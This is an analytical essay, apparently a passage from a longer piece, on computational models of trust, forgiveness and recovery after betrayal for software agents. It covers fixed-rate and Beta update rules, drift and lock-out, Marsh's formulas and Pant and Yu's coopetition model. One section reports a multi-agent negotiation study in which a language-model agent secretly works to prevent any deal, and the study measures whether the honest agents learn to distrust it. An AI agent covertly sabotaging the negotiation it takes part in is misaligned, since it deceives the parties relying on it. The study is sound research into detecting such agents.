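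ElSalamouny and colleagues prefer to model the modes directly with a hidden Markov model, in which the partner switches at random between modes that the truster can't observe. Suppose a partner cooperates 95 per cent of the time in a careful mode and 5 per cent in a careless one, with a 1 per cent chance of switching after each round. After a long run of cooperation, V is 1.82. One defection lowers it only to 1.38, because the partner is still more likely to have slipped in the careful mode than to have switched to the careless one. A second defection in a row lowers it to −0.30. The first defection closes about 16 per cent of the gap between V and the payoff from a defection, and the second closes about 70 per cent, which no fixed learning rate could reproduce. But the truster has to know or learn what the modes are and how often the partner switches, and a short relationship gives it little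 chance to learn this.

### Both rules in language-model agents

Researchers already use both families of rule with language-model agents. *MiniRep* (2026) is about combining several agents' contributions to a debate according to their reputations. Its comparison methods include a moving average with a learning rate of 0.15 and a Beta model with a uniform prior.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate twenty times in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. Each agent's trust in every other started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In two of the methods, the language model scored each counterpart after every negotiation and moved its trust 30 per cent of the way towards that score. One supplied a list of criteria, and the other let the model choose its own. In the third, the language model only counted positive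 and negative observations, and a Beta model with λ = 0.9 computed trust from those counts.

The percentages show how often honest agents trusted the saboteur less than every other counterpart, in the paper's main setting:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rate, given criteria | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Fixed rate, model's own criteria | 98% | 75–89% |
| Beta model | 90–95% | 90–95% |

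The Beta model was the only method that stayed above 89 per cent throughout, so it looks like the safer choice when a designer doesn't know which criteria suit a model. This is weak evidence about the update rules, though, because the methods also differ in the evidence they use. The two fixed-rate methods share one formula, but their results for Gemini are more than 20 points apart, so how the agents judged each negotiation evidently mattered a great deal.

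The Beta model also ranked the saboteur more accurately than it measured the saboteur's trustworthiness. The scores of its honest counterparts rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to where it began, because the agents reported little negative evidence against it. If those scores were probabilities of cooperation in the donation game, V for the saboteur would still be at least 0.26, so a truster with a threshold of zero would keep dealing with it.

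In the fixed-rate methods, the language model also did the arithmetic, which is probably unwise over a long relationship. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that language models' belief updates roughly match correct Bayesian ones early in an interaction but become less accurate as it goes on. A few lines of ordinary code can apply either rule without this problem.

### Starting trust

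A truster whose starting trust is below the threshold θ doesn't interact, so it never sees an outcome that might have raised its trust. If starting trust is too high, experience corrects it. With θ = 0 and α = 0.2, a truster facing a partner that always defects loses 5 units before it stops cooperating if it starts at V = 2, and 2 units if it starts at 0.5 or uses the Beta model with a uniform prior. A truster that refuses a partner that would always have cooperated forgoes 2 units a round, or an average total of 20 at δ = 0.9. When relationships are long, it therefore makes sense to start with somewhat too much trust, or to lower θ for strangers.

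A uniform prior is neutral only about p, so the starting value of V still depends on the payoffs. If a careful job were worth 1.2 units instead of 3, p = 0.5 would mean V = −0.4, and a truster with θ = 0 would never deal with a stranger. For the payments agent that earns 1 unit on a good job and loses 30 on a bad one, V starts at −14.5 and becomes positive only after 30 consecutive good jobs. The truster would have to get that evidence elsewhere, perhaps from trial payments too small to matter.

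Starting trust also limits how much a bad record can hurt a partner that can change its name. A partner whose V has fallen to −0.5 can return under a new name and be treated as a stranger, with a starting V of 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail assume that authentication prevents this.

An established relationship can get stuck in the same way as one that never begins. Once V is below θ and the truster withdraws, it sees no further outcomes, so trust stays the same under either rule. One solution is to apply the forgetting factor once a day instead of once per interaction. At λ = 0.9, if a long run of defections had lowered p to 1/12, it would rise above 1/3 after 22 days without contact, and the truster could try again.

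### Keeping track of uncertainty

Partners with the same V can have records of very different lengths, and the Beta distribution shows how much more uncertain p is when the record is short. After one good and one bad outcome, V is 0.5, but there is a 26 per cent chance that the partner's true p is below 1/3, in which case dealing with it loses money on average. After 100 of each, V is still 0.5, but that chance is negligible.

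TRAVOS, a trust model based on the Beta system, quantifies this difference with a confidence value, which *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes as the share of the Beta distribution that lies within a set range around its mean. If the range extends 0.1 either side of the mean, confidence is about 30 per cent for the partner with two outcomes and over 99 per cent for the one with 200.

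A truster that stores only V and uses a fixed learning rate reacts to the first outcome from a stranger exactly as it would to the hundredth from an old partner. If it also counts its interactions with each partner, it can start with a high rate and lower it as evidence accumulates. A minimum rate, such as 0.1, lets it still respond if the partner changes.

The count also helps a truster notice that a partner has changed. Suppose a partner cooperates 100 times out of 100 and then defects three times in a row. Under the Beta model, the chance of those three defections would be about 1 in 180,000 if the partner's conduct were fixed. The chance would be 1 in 10 for a partner with only one recorded cooperation. The first partner has almost certainly changed, yet V is still 1.89 if the truster does not forget old rounds. A truster that makes this comparison can cut its old counts at once instead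 of forgetting a little after every round.

Trust can therefore support lasting cooperation only if the size of each update fits the evidence. Updates must be large when the truster knows little about a partner or has reason to think the partner has changed, and small when a long, steady record suggests that a bad outcome was a slip.

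## Forgiveness as the rate at which trust changes

Every update moves trust up or down, and one way to define forgiveness is as the size of that movement per round. Under the fixed-rate rule, a truster that expected V and got v has a forgiveness of

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(v - V),$$

where Δ stands for "change in". Agents that deal with each other continuously can use the change per unit of time instead, written dV/dt:

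$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \kappa\,(v - V), \qquad \kappa = -\ln(1-\alpha).$$

With α = 0.2, κ is about 0.22, and both formulas give the same trust at the end of each round.

The definition gives sensible results in the simplest case. If one defection lowers V from 2 to 1.4 and the partner then cooperates steadily, forgiveness is 0.12 in the next round, then 0.10 and 0.08, so trust recovers quickly at first and then more slowly.

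### The partner's share in the rate

The v in the formula depends on what the partner does. Suppose the partner cooperates in only half of all rounds after its defection. The truster then gets 0.5 a round on average, and its trust changes by 0.2 × (0.5 − 1.4) = −0.18 in the next round. Its α is unchanged, but its forgiveness has gone from positive to negative.

| Situation | Trust before the round | Surprise, v − V | Change in trust | Change ÷ surprise |
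| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner cooperates after one defection | 1.40 | 0.60 | +0.12 | 0.2 |
| Partner cooperates after two defections | 0.92 | 1.08 | +0.22 | 0.2 |
| Partner cooperates half the time after one defection | 1.40 | −0.90 on average | −0.18 on average | 0.2 |
| Stranger cooperates at the first meeting | 0.50 | 1.50 | +0.30 | 0.2 |

The raw rate is also higher after two defections than after one, because trust has further to rise. A truster would therefore seem more forgiving the worse its partner had treated it. The rate is highest for a stranger, even though a stranger has done nothing that needs forgiving.

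One repair is to count only recovery after a violation. The truster stores its level of trust from before the violation and counts increases until V returns to that level. This excludes the stranger, who has committed no violation, but the rate still depends on the partner's conduct and on how much trust was lost. Whether a defection counts as a violation also depends on what the truster expected. Once V has fallen to −1, the truster already expects defection, so the defections of a partner that always defects eventually stop counting as violations.

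Another fix is to divide the change in trust by the surprise that caused it. Under the fixed-rate rule, this gives α, which is 0.2 in every row of the table. The ratio describes only the truster, and it also works for other rules. For the Beta model with n earlier outcomes, it is 1/(n + 3). But it measures how strongly the truster responds to any outcome, good or bad, from a friend or a stranger, and forgiveness is only one part of that response.

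The half-life of recovery is more specific. It is the number of consecutive cooperations after which the truster has regained half the trust it lost. For the fixed-rate rule this is

$$\text{half-life} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

or 3.1 rounds at α = 0.2. The half-life avoids the problem of the partner's conduct by assuming a standard partner, one that cooperates from now on. It also allows comparisons between rules that have no parameter in common. Under the Beta model without forgetting, a truster that suffers one defection after ten cooperations has a half-life of about 4 rounds. After a hundred cooperations, the half-life is about 34 rounds.

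That second figure makes the truster look far less forgiving than it is. After a hundred cooperations, one defection lowers V by only 0.03 units, so the truster still trusts its partner almost as much as before during the 34 rounds it takes to regain half the loss. A half-life is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the loss.

### Quick to forgive and quick to lose trust

A single learning rate ties the size of the loss to the speed of recovery. After one defection and k cooperations, a truster that began at V = 2 is still short of its old trust by

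$$3\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k.$$

Raising α makes this shortfall larger at first but also makes it fade faster. If the truster keeps interacting, these effects cancel, because the shortfall summed over all later rounds is 3α × 1/α = 3 whatever α is.

| Learning rate α | Trust right after one defection | Trust three cooperations later | Shortfall summed over all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 3 |
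| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.69 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.81 | 3 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 3 |

The bottom row corresponds to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. In the eCampusOntario textbook, Marsh describes tit-for-tat as very forgiving because it has maximum trust after a good experience and minimum trust after a bad one, so one good round is enough to restore the relationship. But it also reacts to a single defection as strongly as any strategy can. The truster with α = 0.05 has a half-life of 13.5 rounds, which makes it the least forgiving of the four by that measure. Yet it would tolerate 21 defections in a row before its trust fell below zero, which most people would call forgiving.

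With one α, a designer can choose between a short, deep loss of trust and a long, shallow one, but cannot make the truster more lenient overall. That requires a separate rate for gains. If the rate for losses stays at 0.2 but the rate for gains is 0.4, the summed shortfall drops from 3 to 1.5. A designer can also set a lower rate for gains than for losses, so that violations do lasting damage. In both cases, forgiveness is a separate setting, the rate for gains after a violation.

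### Lock-out

These recovery figures assume that the truster keeps interacting. Once V is below θ and the truster withdraws, its trust stops changing. With θ = 0 and α = 0.2, five straight defections take trust from 2 to

$$-1 + 3 \times 0.8^5 \approx -0.02.$$

Trust then stays at −0.02 permanently. The truster still has a learning rate of 0.2, so it would count as a fairly quick forgiver by the ratio of change to surprise, but in practice its forgiveness is zero, like a grim-trigger player's. The truster with α = 1 fares worst, because a single defection lowers its trust to −1 and ends the relationship.

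Lock-out also affects good partners. A partner that cooperates at random in 90 per cent of rounds is worth 1.7 units a round on average. A truster with α = 0.5 and θ = 0 leaves this partner as soon as it sees two defections in a row, which happens after 110 rounds on average. It then forgoes an average of 1.7 units in every later round.

A truster that responds by defecting instead of leaving can still recover its trust. It continues to see whether the partner cooperates, so it can revise p, its estimate of the probability of cooperation, and use it to calculate what V would be if it cooperated again. Tit-for-tat recovers in this way. But the partner has to keep cooperating while the truster defects, and many partners won't.

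One remedy for a truster that has left is drift, a small movement of trust back towards its starting value in every round without contact. Forgetting by the day has this effect in the Beta model, and a truster with a fixed learning rate can do the same directly. With a starting value of 0.5 and a drift of 1 per cent,

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.01\,(0.5 - V).$$

From −0.02, trust climbs above zero after 4 rounds and the truster tries again. If the partner now cooperates, V jumps to about 0.40 and the truster continues to trust. If the partner defects, V drops to about −0.20, and roughly 33 rounds pass before the next attempt. The truster therefore loses about 1 unit every 34 rounds to a partner that never reforms.

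Drift works only if the starting value is above θ, so it can't help a truster that would refuse strangers. It can also be too slow to help in a relationship that lasts ten rounds on average, since getting from V = −1 back above zero takes 110 rounds.

The alternative to drift is to schedule occasional trial interactions without adjusting V between them. Against a partner that always defects, a trial every 20 rounds loses an average of 0.05 units a round, somewhat more than drift does in the example. But a reformed partner never waits more than 20 rounds for a trial, however low V has fallen. One good trial raises V from −0.02 to 0.39, while it takes two to bring V above zero from −1.

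Whether a trial is worth its price depends on the chance r that the partner has reformed. Suppose a reformed partner always cooperates, and the truster leaves for good if the trial fails. The trial yields 2/(1 − δ) with probability r and −1 otherwise, while staying away yields nothing. It pays when

$$r \ge \frac{1-\delta}{3-\delta},$$

which is about 5 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 20 per cent at δ = 0.5. In a long relationship, a truster should be willing to test even a partner it thinks is almost certainly still defecting.

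The main argument against drift is that it raises V when the truster has learned nothing. If the truster uses V to compare partners, or passes it on to others, the figure partly reflects how much time has passed. But time can be evidence if partners change. The partner with a careful and a careless mode, for example, has a 1 per cent chance of switching after each round. If it keeps switching while the two agents are apart, the correct value of V drifts towards 0.5 by 2 per cent of the remaining gap each round. For a partner whose conduct is fixed, V should stay where it is, and trials are the better tool.

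Designers of online markets have tried both remedies. *Improving the Efficiency of an Online Marketplace by Incorporating Forgiveness Mechanism* (Binmad and Li, 2017) describes a "rebootstrap rate" that Griffiths proposed in 2006. When a truster distrusts every agent that could do a job, it picks the one it distrusts least, which breaks the deadlock. The paper also describes a model by Burete and colleagues in which an offender's reputation recovers after a long enough period without contact, as it would under drift.

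Binmad and Li's own mechanism chooses which distrusted sellers get another chance. It adds up a seller's past dealings with the buyer, its apology and its importance to the buyer, then subtracts the severity of the offence and an estimate of intent. The estimate of intent comes from the seller's record, so a failure by a seller with many successful sales looks less deliberate. They report that the mechanism made a simulated market of 50 sellers and 100 buyers more efficient. However, the simulation favours forgiveness because a random draw decides which sellers are defective in each period, so a seller's past failures do little to predict its later behaviour.

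Marsh gives another reason to let offenders back in. On a platform where agents can easily change their names, an agent that expects forgiveness has less reason to disappear and return under a new one. Under the drift rule, a partner with a V of −0.02 gets another chance after 4 rounds. It could get one immediately under a new name, but it would lose anything else attached to the old name. At a V of −1, the wait is 110 rounds, and changing names is clearly the better option for the partner.

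### Forgiving without trusting again

Many philosophers would object that none of this is forgiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* describes a common view that forgiving is fundamentally about how one feels toward a wrongdoer, and usually involves overcoming resentment. On this view, restoring the relationship is separate. Somebody can forgive a wrongdoer who has secretly moved abroad, or one whom it would be unwise to let close again. People also resume relationships for purely practical reasons without forgiving.

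A software agent may not feel resentment, but it can have something that plays a similar role. Suppose the truster can file a complaint that loses it 0.5 units and its partner 2. An agent that files a complaint after every violation, despite gaining nothing from it, could stop complaining and still refuse to order another translation. In everyday terms it has forgiven its partner, yet V is still −0.02. Another agent might resume orders because the translator is the only one available, but keep filing complaints. V then rises with each good job, even though the agent has not forgiven the translator in the everyday sense.

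Some definitions of forgiveness put less weight on feeling. Bishop Joseph Butler argued in 1726 that a person can forgive and still feel resentment, provided it doesn't lead to revenge. The philosopher Leo Zaibert defines forgiving as deliberately refusing to punish. A designer could program either of these more easily than the loss of an emotion. But philosophers disagree about whether forgiving someone rules out punishing them, and Russell and Warmke (2026) note in *Supplement to Forgiveness* that scholars dispute even whether Kant thought one could forgive somebody and continue to punish them. V doesn't record whether the truster is punishing its partner, so an agent that needs a definition of forgiveness based on punishment has to store that information separately.

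Trust can also return when there was nothing to forgive. Suppose an automatic quality check flags a good translation as bad, and V falls from 2 to 1.4. The next day the truster finds the fault in the check and deletes the false outcome, so V returns to 2 in one step. This gain of 0.6 is five times the gain from a cooperative round. Philosophers would call the partner's conduct *justified*, meaning that the partner did nothing wrong.

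With an *excuse*, the loss is real but the partner is not to blame, as when a power cut stops the translator from delivering and the truster loses 1 unit. How far V should recover depends on how likely such failures are to happen again. V can return almost to 2 if power cuts are rare, but should stay low if the translator's servers fail every week, even if the translator is blameless. To measure forgiveness, a truster therefore has to leave out increases in V that come from correcting or reinterpreting the record, and count only those that occur while it still regards the event as a violation.

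The objection is strongest against drift. The mere fading of resentment over the years does not count as forgiveness on most accounts, because the victim has to give up the resentment for a reason. Hieronymi (1999) makes the same point about a pill that removes resentment, and holds that genuine forgiveness requires a change of view. A truster whose V rises by 1 per cent of the gap each round has no reason for its change of mind, unless the drift reflects a belief that the partner may have changed.

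Forgiving is sometimes closer to revising an expectation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hieronymi argues in a later paper that people typically stop resenting a wrong when they no longer judge that it is a present threat. A truster that stops treating an old defection as a sign of future losses makes a similar revision. Green (2021), in *Forgiveness and the Repairing of Epistemic Trust*, criticises philosophers for neglecting how people repair trust in one another as sources of knowledge. It therefore seems that recovering trust is often part of forgiving, and is the part that an agent can compute from payoffs. Because forgiving involves more than this, a designer who labels a learning rate "forgiveness" is likely to be misunderstood.

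### Forgiveness as a decision

Vasalou and Pitt (2005) also separate forgiveness from trust in *Reinventing Forgiveness*. They wanted to bring forgiveness into online communities, where reputation scores punished members for honest mistakes and gave them no way to make amends. In their design, each member has a software agent that advises whether to forgive an offence, but the member decides.

The agent first calculates a forgiveness percentage from how severe the offence was, whether it looked intentional, and how often the offender had done such things before. It then weighs this against any apology or repair, the benefits and costs of the past relationship, and the victim's empathy for the offender. The judgement of the offence counts most, so an apology may be enough for a minor lapse but not for a serious one. Vasalou and Pitt planned to get the ratings from a survey of the community's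 users, and the 2005 paper contains no test of the model.

One of their examples is a student, Nick, who hands in his part of a team assignment two days late. This may lower the whole team's grade, but he has always been on time before and had several exams the previous week. His teammates forgive him, and he offers to do more of the next assignment. The model bases the decision to forgive on a percentage and contains no rate. Forgiveness also doesn't have to raise trust, since other past behaviour may prevent that.

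In this example, forgiveness comes before good behaviour and helps to cause it. Vasalou and Pitt cite psychological research in which forgiving an unintended offence often prompted the offender to make amends, while punishing it led to anger and less compliance. A rule that raises trust only after good outcomes leaves out this effect. The expected-value definition can include it, because V depends on the truster's own action. If Nick would do careful work 90 per cent of the time after being forgiven but only 50 per cent of the time after being punished, then in donation-game payoffs V is 1.7 for a truster that forgives him and 0.5 for one that punishes him. The truster can see that forgiving is better before Nick has done anything to earn it. Vasalou and Pitt acknowledge the risk that some offenders will take forgiveness as permission to keep offending.

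The same approach did raise trust in later work. *In praise of forgiveness* (Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt, 2008) studied one-off online interactions and found that a system designed to encourage forgiveness could restore a victim's trust in an offender. Marsh describes the change as a one-step function in which the offender apologises and the victim forgives. This jump has no useful dV/dt because it happens in an instant, but its half-life is zero.

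### Forgiveness as a delayed recovery

The closest precedent for treating forgiveness as a rate is the model in *Examining Trust, Forgiveness and Regret as Computational Concepts* (Marsh and Briggs, 2009), which extends Marsh's earlier formulas for trust. Marsh writes of a "rate of forgiveness" that depends on how bad the violation was, how forgiving the truster is, and whether the partner has apologised or expressed regret.

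The eCampusOntario textbook sets out the formulas. After a violation the truster first lowers its trust. It then waits for a time that Marsh calls its forgiveness trait, although a higher value means a less forgiving agent. When the wait is over, trust rises by

$$\frac{\text{partner's regret} - \text{truster's regret} + \text{importance of relationship}}{\text{forgiveness trait}} \times \text{earlier trust}.$$

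The truster's regret is the value it expected minus the value it got, multiplied by a factor for how important the matter was to it. Apart from that factor, regret is the surprise v − V with the sign reversed. A worse violation therefore causes more regret and a smaller recovery.

Suppose trust falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after the violation, the relationship's importance is 0.4, the truster's regret is 0.3 and its forgiveness trait is 0.5. If the partner shows no regret, trust rises by 0.12, to 0.22. If the partner's regret is also 0.3, trust rises by 0.48, to 0.58, which recovers nearly all the loss.

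The trait affects both the size of each step and the time before it, so the average rate of recovery is proportional to one over the trait squared. Doubling the trait makes an agent wait twice as long for half the gain, so it recovers a quarter as fast on average.

This model avoids the problem of a single α because how far trust falls depends on a different trait, which Marsh calls understanding. A designer can therefore build an agent that loses little trust and regains it slowly, or the reverse. Trust can also recover during a lock-out, because the formula for the increase doesn't need a new outcome. The model works like drift, except that the speed depends on the severity of the offence and the partner's regret.

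However, the formula has some strange results. If the partner's regret in the example is 0.5, trust rises by 0.72 to 0.82, well above its level before the violation. A partner that can fake regret could therefore gain trust by offending and then apologising. If the partner shows no regret and the relationship's importance is only 0.1, the step is −0.24, so the truster's "forgiveness" lowers its trust further. To prevent these results, a designer would have to cap trust at its level before the violation and rule out negative steps.

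Marsh also sets a limit of forgivability, equal to −(1 − forgiveness trait). Once trust falls below this limit, it never changes again. An agent with a trait of 0.5 has a limit of −0.5, and one with a trait of 0.9 has a limit of −0.1. This lock-out is deliberate, and it makes sense when a partner could do great harm if given another chance. The formula requires the trait to be between 0 and 1, but the trait also measures time in rounds. An agent that waits ten rounds, with a trait of 10, would have a limit of +9, which is above the top of Marsh's trust scale, so it could never forgive anything.

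In Marsh and Briggs's model, the forgiveness trait affects whether trust recovers, when it starts to recover and how fast. A rate describes only the speed, but the half-life can also include the delay. A truster that waits ten rounds and then recovers at α = 0.2 has regained half the lost trust about 13 rounds after the violation, provided the partner cooperates throughout the recovery.

Forgiveness as a rate can support cooperation if an agent sets how fast it regains trust separately from how fast it loses it, and keeps enough contact with a distrusted partner to notice when that partner starts to cooperate.

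## Models in which trust is lost faster than it returns

With separate rates for gains and losses, the fixed-rate rule becomes

$$V \leftarrow \begin{cases} V + \alpha_+\,(v - V) & \text{if } v \ge V \\ V + \alpha_-\,(v - V) & \text{if } v < V \end{cases}$$

If α₋ is 0.3 and α₊ is 0.1, one defection lowers V from 2 to 1.1, and a partner that then cooperates steadily needs 6.6 rounds to recover half the loss. The shortfall summed over all later rounds is 9 units, compared with 3 when the rates are equal.

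Trust can also fall faster than it rises when the two rates are equal. At V = 1.25, a cooperation in the donation game is 0.75 above expectation and a defection is 2.25 below it, so the defection moves trust three times as far, whatever the value of α. An observer who sees trust fall three times as fast as it rises therefore can't conclude that the truster uses two different rates.

Pant and Yu study alliances between firms that cooperate and compete at the same time. Their model, published in October 2025 and revised in January 2026, adds a record of past damage, which is more restrictive than a second rate because it is meant to limit how far trust can ever recover.

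### Pant and Yu's equations

Each round starts with a signal that compares the partner's contribution, a, with a baseline, a₀:

$$s = \tanh\big(\kappa\,(a - a_0)\big)$$

The baseline may come from a contract, past practice or industry norms. The parameter κ, usually 1, sets the sensitivity. The tanh function keeps the signal between −1 and 1, so with κ at 1, a contribution 1 unit above the baseline gives a signal of 0.76 and one 3 units above gives 0.995.

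Trust, T, runs from 0 to 1 and changes by

$$\Delta T = \begin{cases} \lambda_+\, s\,(1-T)\,\Theta & \text{if } s > 0 \\ \lambda_-\, s\,T\,(1+\xi D) & \text{if } s \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The typical rates are λ₊ = 0.10 for building trust and λ₋ = 0.30 for eroding it. D measures how much the truster depends on the partner, from 0 to 1, and ξ, typically 0.5, sets how much that dependence magnifies a loss. Θ is the trust ceiling, equal to 1 − R, where R is the damage to the partner's reputation:

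$$R \leftarrow R + \mu\,\max(-s,\,0)\,(1-R) - \delta_R\,R$$

A violation adds damage at a rate of μ = 0.60, and existing damage fades by 3 per cent each round (δ_R = 0.03).

The actual ratio of loss to gain depends on the level of trust, because losses are proportional to T and gains to 1 − T. If damage and dependence are left out, a violation at T = 0.5 lowers trust three times as much as an equally strong cooperation raises it. At T = 0.9 the ratio is 27, and below T = 0.25 trust rises faster than it falls.

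T also differs from V, because the signal measures conduct against a norm without counting what the truster gains. Suppose translators normally do 10 per cent of their jobs carefully, and one translator does 20 per cent carefully every month. Each monthly signal is positive, so T rises towards 1, even though V is −0.4 and the truster loses money on the average job.

### One violation, worked through

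In an example from *Trust Dynamics*, the documentation for software that implements the model, trust starts at 0.50 with no damage. A violation lowers trust to 0.30 and raises damage to 0.40, which sets the ceiling on trust at 0.60. Ten periods of cooperation raise trust to 0.58, and after fifty it has levelled off at 0.60.

The typical parameters don't produce these numbers. Damage of 0.40 from one violation requires a signal of −0.67, which would lower trust only to 0.40, or to 0.35 if the truster depended on the partner completely. The recovery is also faster than a building rate of 0.10 allows.

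How trust changes after the violation depends on which version of the building rule the truster uses. In the documentation, trust grows by λ₊s(Θ − T) instead of λ₊s(1 − T)Θ. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), a later report on the research programme, likewise describes trust as building according to the gap below the ceiling. In the table, both versions start at T = 0.30 and Θ = 0.60, with the strongest possible cooperation, s = 1.

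| | Trust after 10 periods | Trust after 50 periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figures in the example | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Documentation's rule, damage never fades | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Documentation's rule, damage fades by 3% | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Original rule, damage never fades | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Original rule, damage fades by 3% | 0.64 | 0.99 |

In the original rule, Θ multiplies the speed of recovery rather than capping trust, so damage slows recovery but trust still approaches 1. The documentation's rule does set a ceiling, but the ceiling rises as damage fades with a half-life of about 23 periods. Trust passes its old level of 0.50 after nine periods and 0.60 after fifteen. A violation sets a permanent limit only if the truster never forgets the damage.

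The documentation's rule can also lower trust in a partner who cooperates after a violation, a side effect that a designer would have to remove. If a full-strength violation takes trust from 0.90 to 0.63, the new ceiling is 0.40. Because this ceiling is below current trust, the next cooperative round lowers trust to about 0.61.

### What the 78,125 settings measured

Pant and Yu tested the model in standard scenarios, using every combination of five values for each of seven parameters (5⁷ = 78,125 combinations). The median ratio of trust's erosion rate to its building rate was 3.0, with a range from 1 to 9, and they present this as a robust emergent property of the model.

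However, the ratio Pant and Yu report is λ₋/λ₊, and both rates are inputs, so nothing that happens in a simulation could change it. The grid contains only 25 pairs of these rates, and the median ratio is 3 because they centred λ₋ on 0.30 and λ₊ on 0.10. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which describes a platform for training agents in such relationships, presents the 3:1 ratio more plainly as a setting motivated by research on human trust. The finding that high dependence speeds up erosion by 27 per cent also follows from the inputs. With ξ = 0.5, the factor 1 + ξD is 1.40 at high dependence and 1.10 at low dependence, and 1.40/1.10 is 1.27.

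The recovery figure requires a simulation. Pant and Yu let the partner cooperate for 35 periods after a severe violation, then divided the resulting trust in the partner by the trust before the violation. The median ratio was 1.11, and in more than three quarters of the settings the ratio was above 1, meaning that the partner ended up more trusted than before the violation.

Trust recovered to 111 per cent of its level before the violation, which is a shortfall only compared with the level it would have reached without the violation. *Trust Dynamics* puts that level at about 98 per cent, which leaves "~9% permanent damage". The 98 per cent is presumably relative to full trust. If so, the figures are consistent if trust was about 0.80 when the violation occurred, since it would then have recovered to 1.11 × 0.80 = 0.89, which is 0.09 below 0.98. Trust was still growing at the time, and the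 violation prevented some of that growth.

The evidence does not support the word "permanent". The measurement stops after 35 periods, and damage fades by 1 to 5 per cent a period in every setting tested, so the gap should keep shrinking.

I also doubt that the ceiling causes the gap. If it did, recovery should be worse when violations do more damage, but Pant and Yu report a correlation of 0.000 between recovery and μ. They also report that recovery has a correlation of 0.817 with the building rate and −0.817 with the erosion rate. These can't both be right, because parameters vary independently in a full grid, so their squared correlations with one outcome can add up to at most 1, and these two add up to 1.33. I would therefore put little weight on the size of the recovery effect until somebody reruns the simulations.

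### The Renault-Nissan case

Pant and Yu also applied the model to the alliance that Renault and Nissan formed in 1999. The alliance went well for many years, then fell into crisis in November 2018, when prosecutors in Tokyo arrested Carlos Ghosn, the executive who had led Nissan's recovery. In the simulation, trust rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, collapses to 0.15 within four periods and recovers to 0.45 by the end.

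The model scored 49 out of 60 points for its match to this history. Pant and Yu designed the scoring scheme, chose the parameters from accounts of the case and awarded the points themselves. Nobody had measured trust between the firms, so Pant and Yu compared the simulated trust levels with descriptions such as "gold standard" and "functional but limited".

At least 25 of the model's 49 points follow from the inputs Pant and Yu chose. The model earned 15 points for moving trust in the right direction in all five phases, but they had set cooperation above the baseline for the good phases and below it for the crisis, and the equations raise trust in the first case and lower it in the second. It earned 5 more because trust eroded at least 1.5 times as fast as it built, but they had set the erosion rate at three times the building rate. Another 5 were for reputation damage above 0.3, a level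 that a single full-strength violation exceeds.

The test of incomplete recovery is less automatic, but it still uses the same evidence to set up the model and to test it. Pant and Yu made damage fade slowly in the model partly because commentators were still bringing up the 2018 crisis in 2025, and this slow fading then kept simulated trust low in 2025. They acknowledge that the model explains the history after the fact and did not predict it. Simulated trust was also still rising at the end, from 0.25 to 0.45 over the last nine periods, so the case illustrates slow recovery but gives little evidence that recovery has a limit.

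The documentation gives the same total of 49, but it scores each of five phases out of 12 and uses yearly steps and different parameter values, which makes the score harder to interpret. The case shows that the equations can produce a plausible story about one alliance. This is useful for a designer, but it is weak evidence for a ratio of 3 or for a ceiling.

### Confidence after a betrayal

A betrayal can lower an agent's confidence in its own forecasts as well as its trust. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) models this confidence separately from trust. In active inference, an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and favours the plans that score best under it. Precision is how firmly the agent commits to the best-scoring plan instead of spreading its choices over several.

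Their agent plays an investment game with four scripted partners. In the version with partner choice, it picks a partner each round and invests between 0 and 5 units. It gains half its investment if the partner cooperates and loses all of it if the partner defects. For an investment of 5, V = 7.5p − 5, so the agent profits on average when p is above two thirds. The agent estimates each partner's type, such as cooperator or exploiter, and its current stance, from trusting to hostile.

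The affective mechanism works alongside these beliefs. After each response, the agent looks up the probability, π, that it had given to that response and calculates

$$\phi = g\,\ln\frac{\pi}{0.5},$$

where g is a gain that sets how strongly confidence reacts. A positive φ raises precision for that partner and a negative φ lowers it. With the default gain of 3, a response the agent thought 90 per cent likely gives +1.8, while one it thought 10 per cent likely gives −4.8. Surprises can therefore shake confidence more than successful forecasts build it, without a separate rate for losses.

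The agent becomes as confident about a partner that always defects as about one that always cooperates, because both are easy to predict. This confidence is therefore not trust in the sense of V. In the simulations, precision had a partial correlation of −0.66 with surprise and only 0.09 with payoff.

To study forgiveness, Shah and Pashea made one partner a trusting cooperator in rounds 1–80, a hostile exploiter in rounds 81–120 and a trusting cooperator again in rounds 121–200. The partner's probability of cooperating was 95 per cent as a trusting cooperator and 10 per cent as a hostile exploiter. They ran 20 simulations for each profile (a combination of gain and initial confidence). They measured re-engagement as the share of the last 80 rounds in which the agent chose the reformed partner.

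| Profile | Re-engagement | Average rounds until return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low initial confidence, high gain | 0.53 | 14.5 |
| Low initial confidence, low gain | 0.68 | 6.7 |
| Default | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| High initial confidence, high gain | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| High initial confidence, low gain | 0.61 | 7.9 |
| No affective mechanism | 0.59 | 12.4 |

An agent choosing among the four partners at random would score 0.25, so every version went back to the reformed partner fairly often. The version without the mechanism went back as often as the default, and its score is in the middle of the range, so ordinary belief updating seems to be enough to make an agent return. The mechanism may change how often or how soon the agent returns, but Shah and Pashea give no margins of error, and with 20 runs, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

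The waiting times need particular care because they include only the runs in which the agent returned, which were 16 to 20 of the 20 runs for each profile. The runs with no recorded return look like the lock-out that stops a truster from learning that its partner has changed.

In another test, a partner turned hostile at round 31 of 120. Over 30 runs, the agent with the mechanism earned 58 units more on average than the one without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 38 to 82. The mechanism can therefore be useful, even though this experiment gives no sign that it makes an agent more forgiving.

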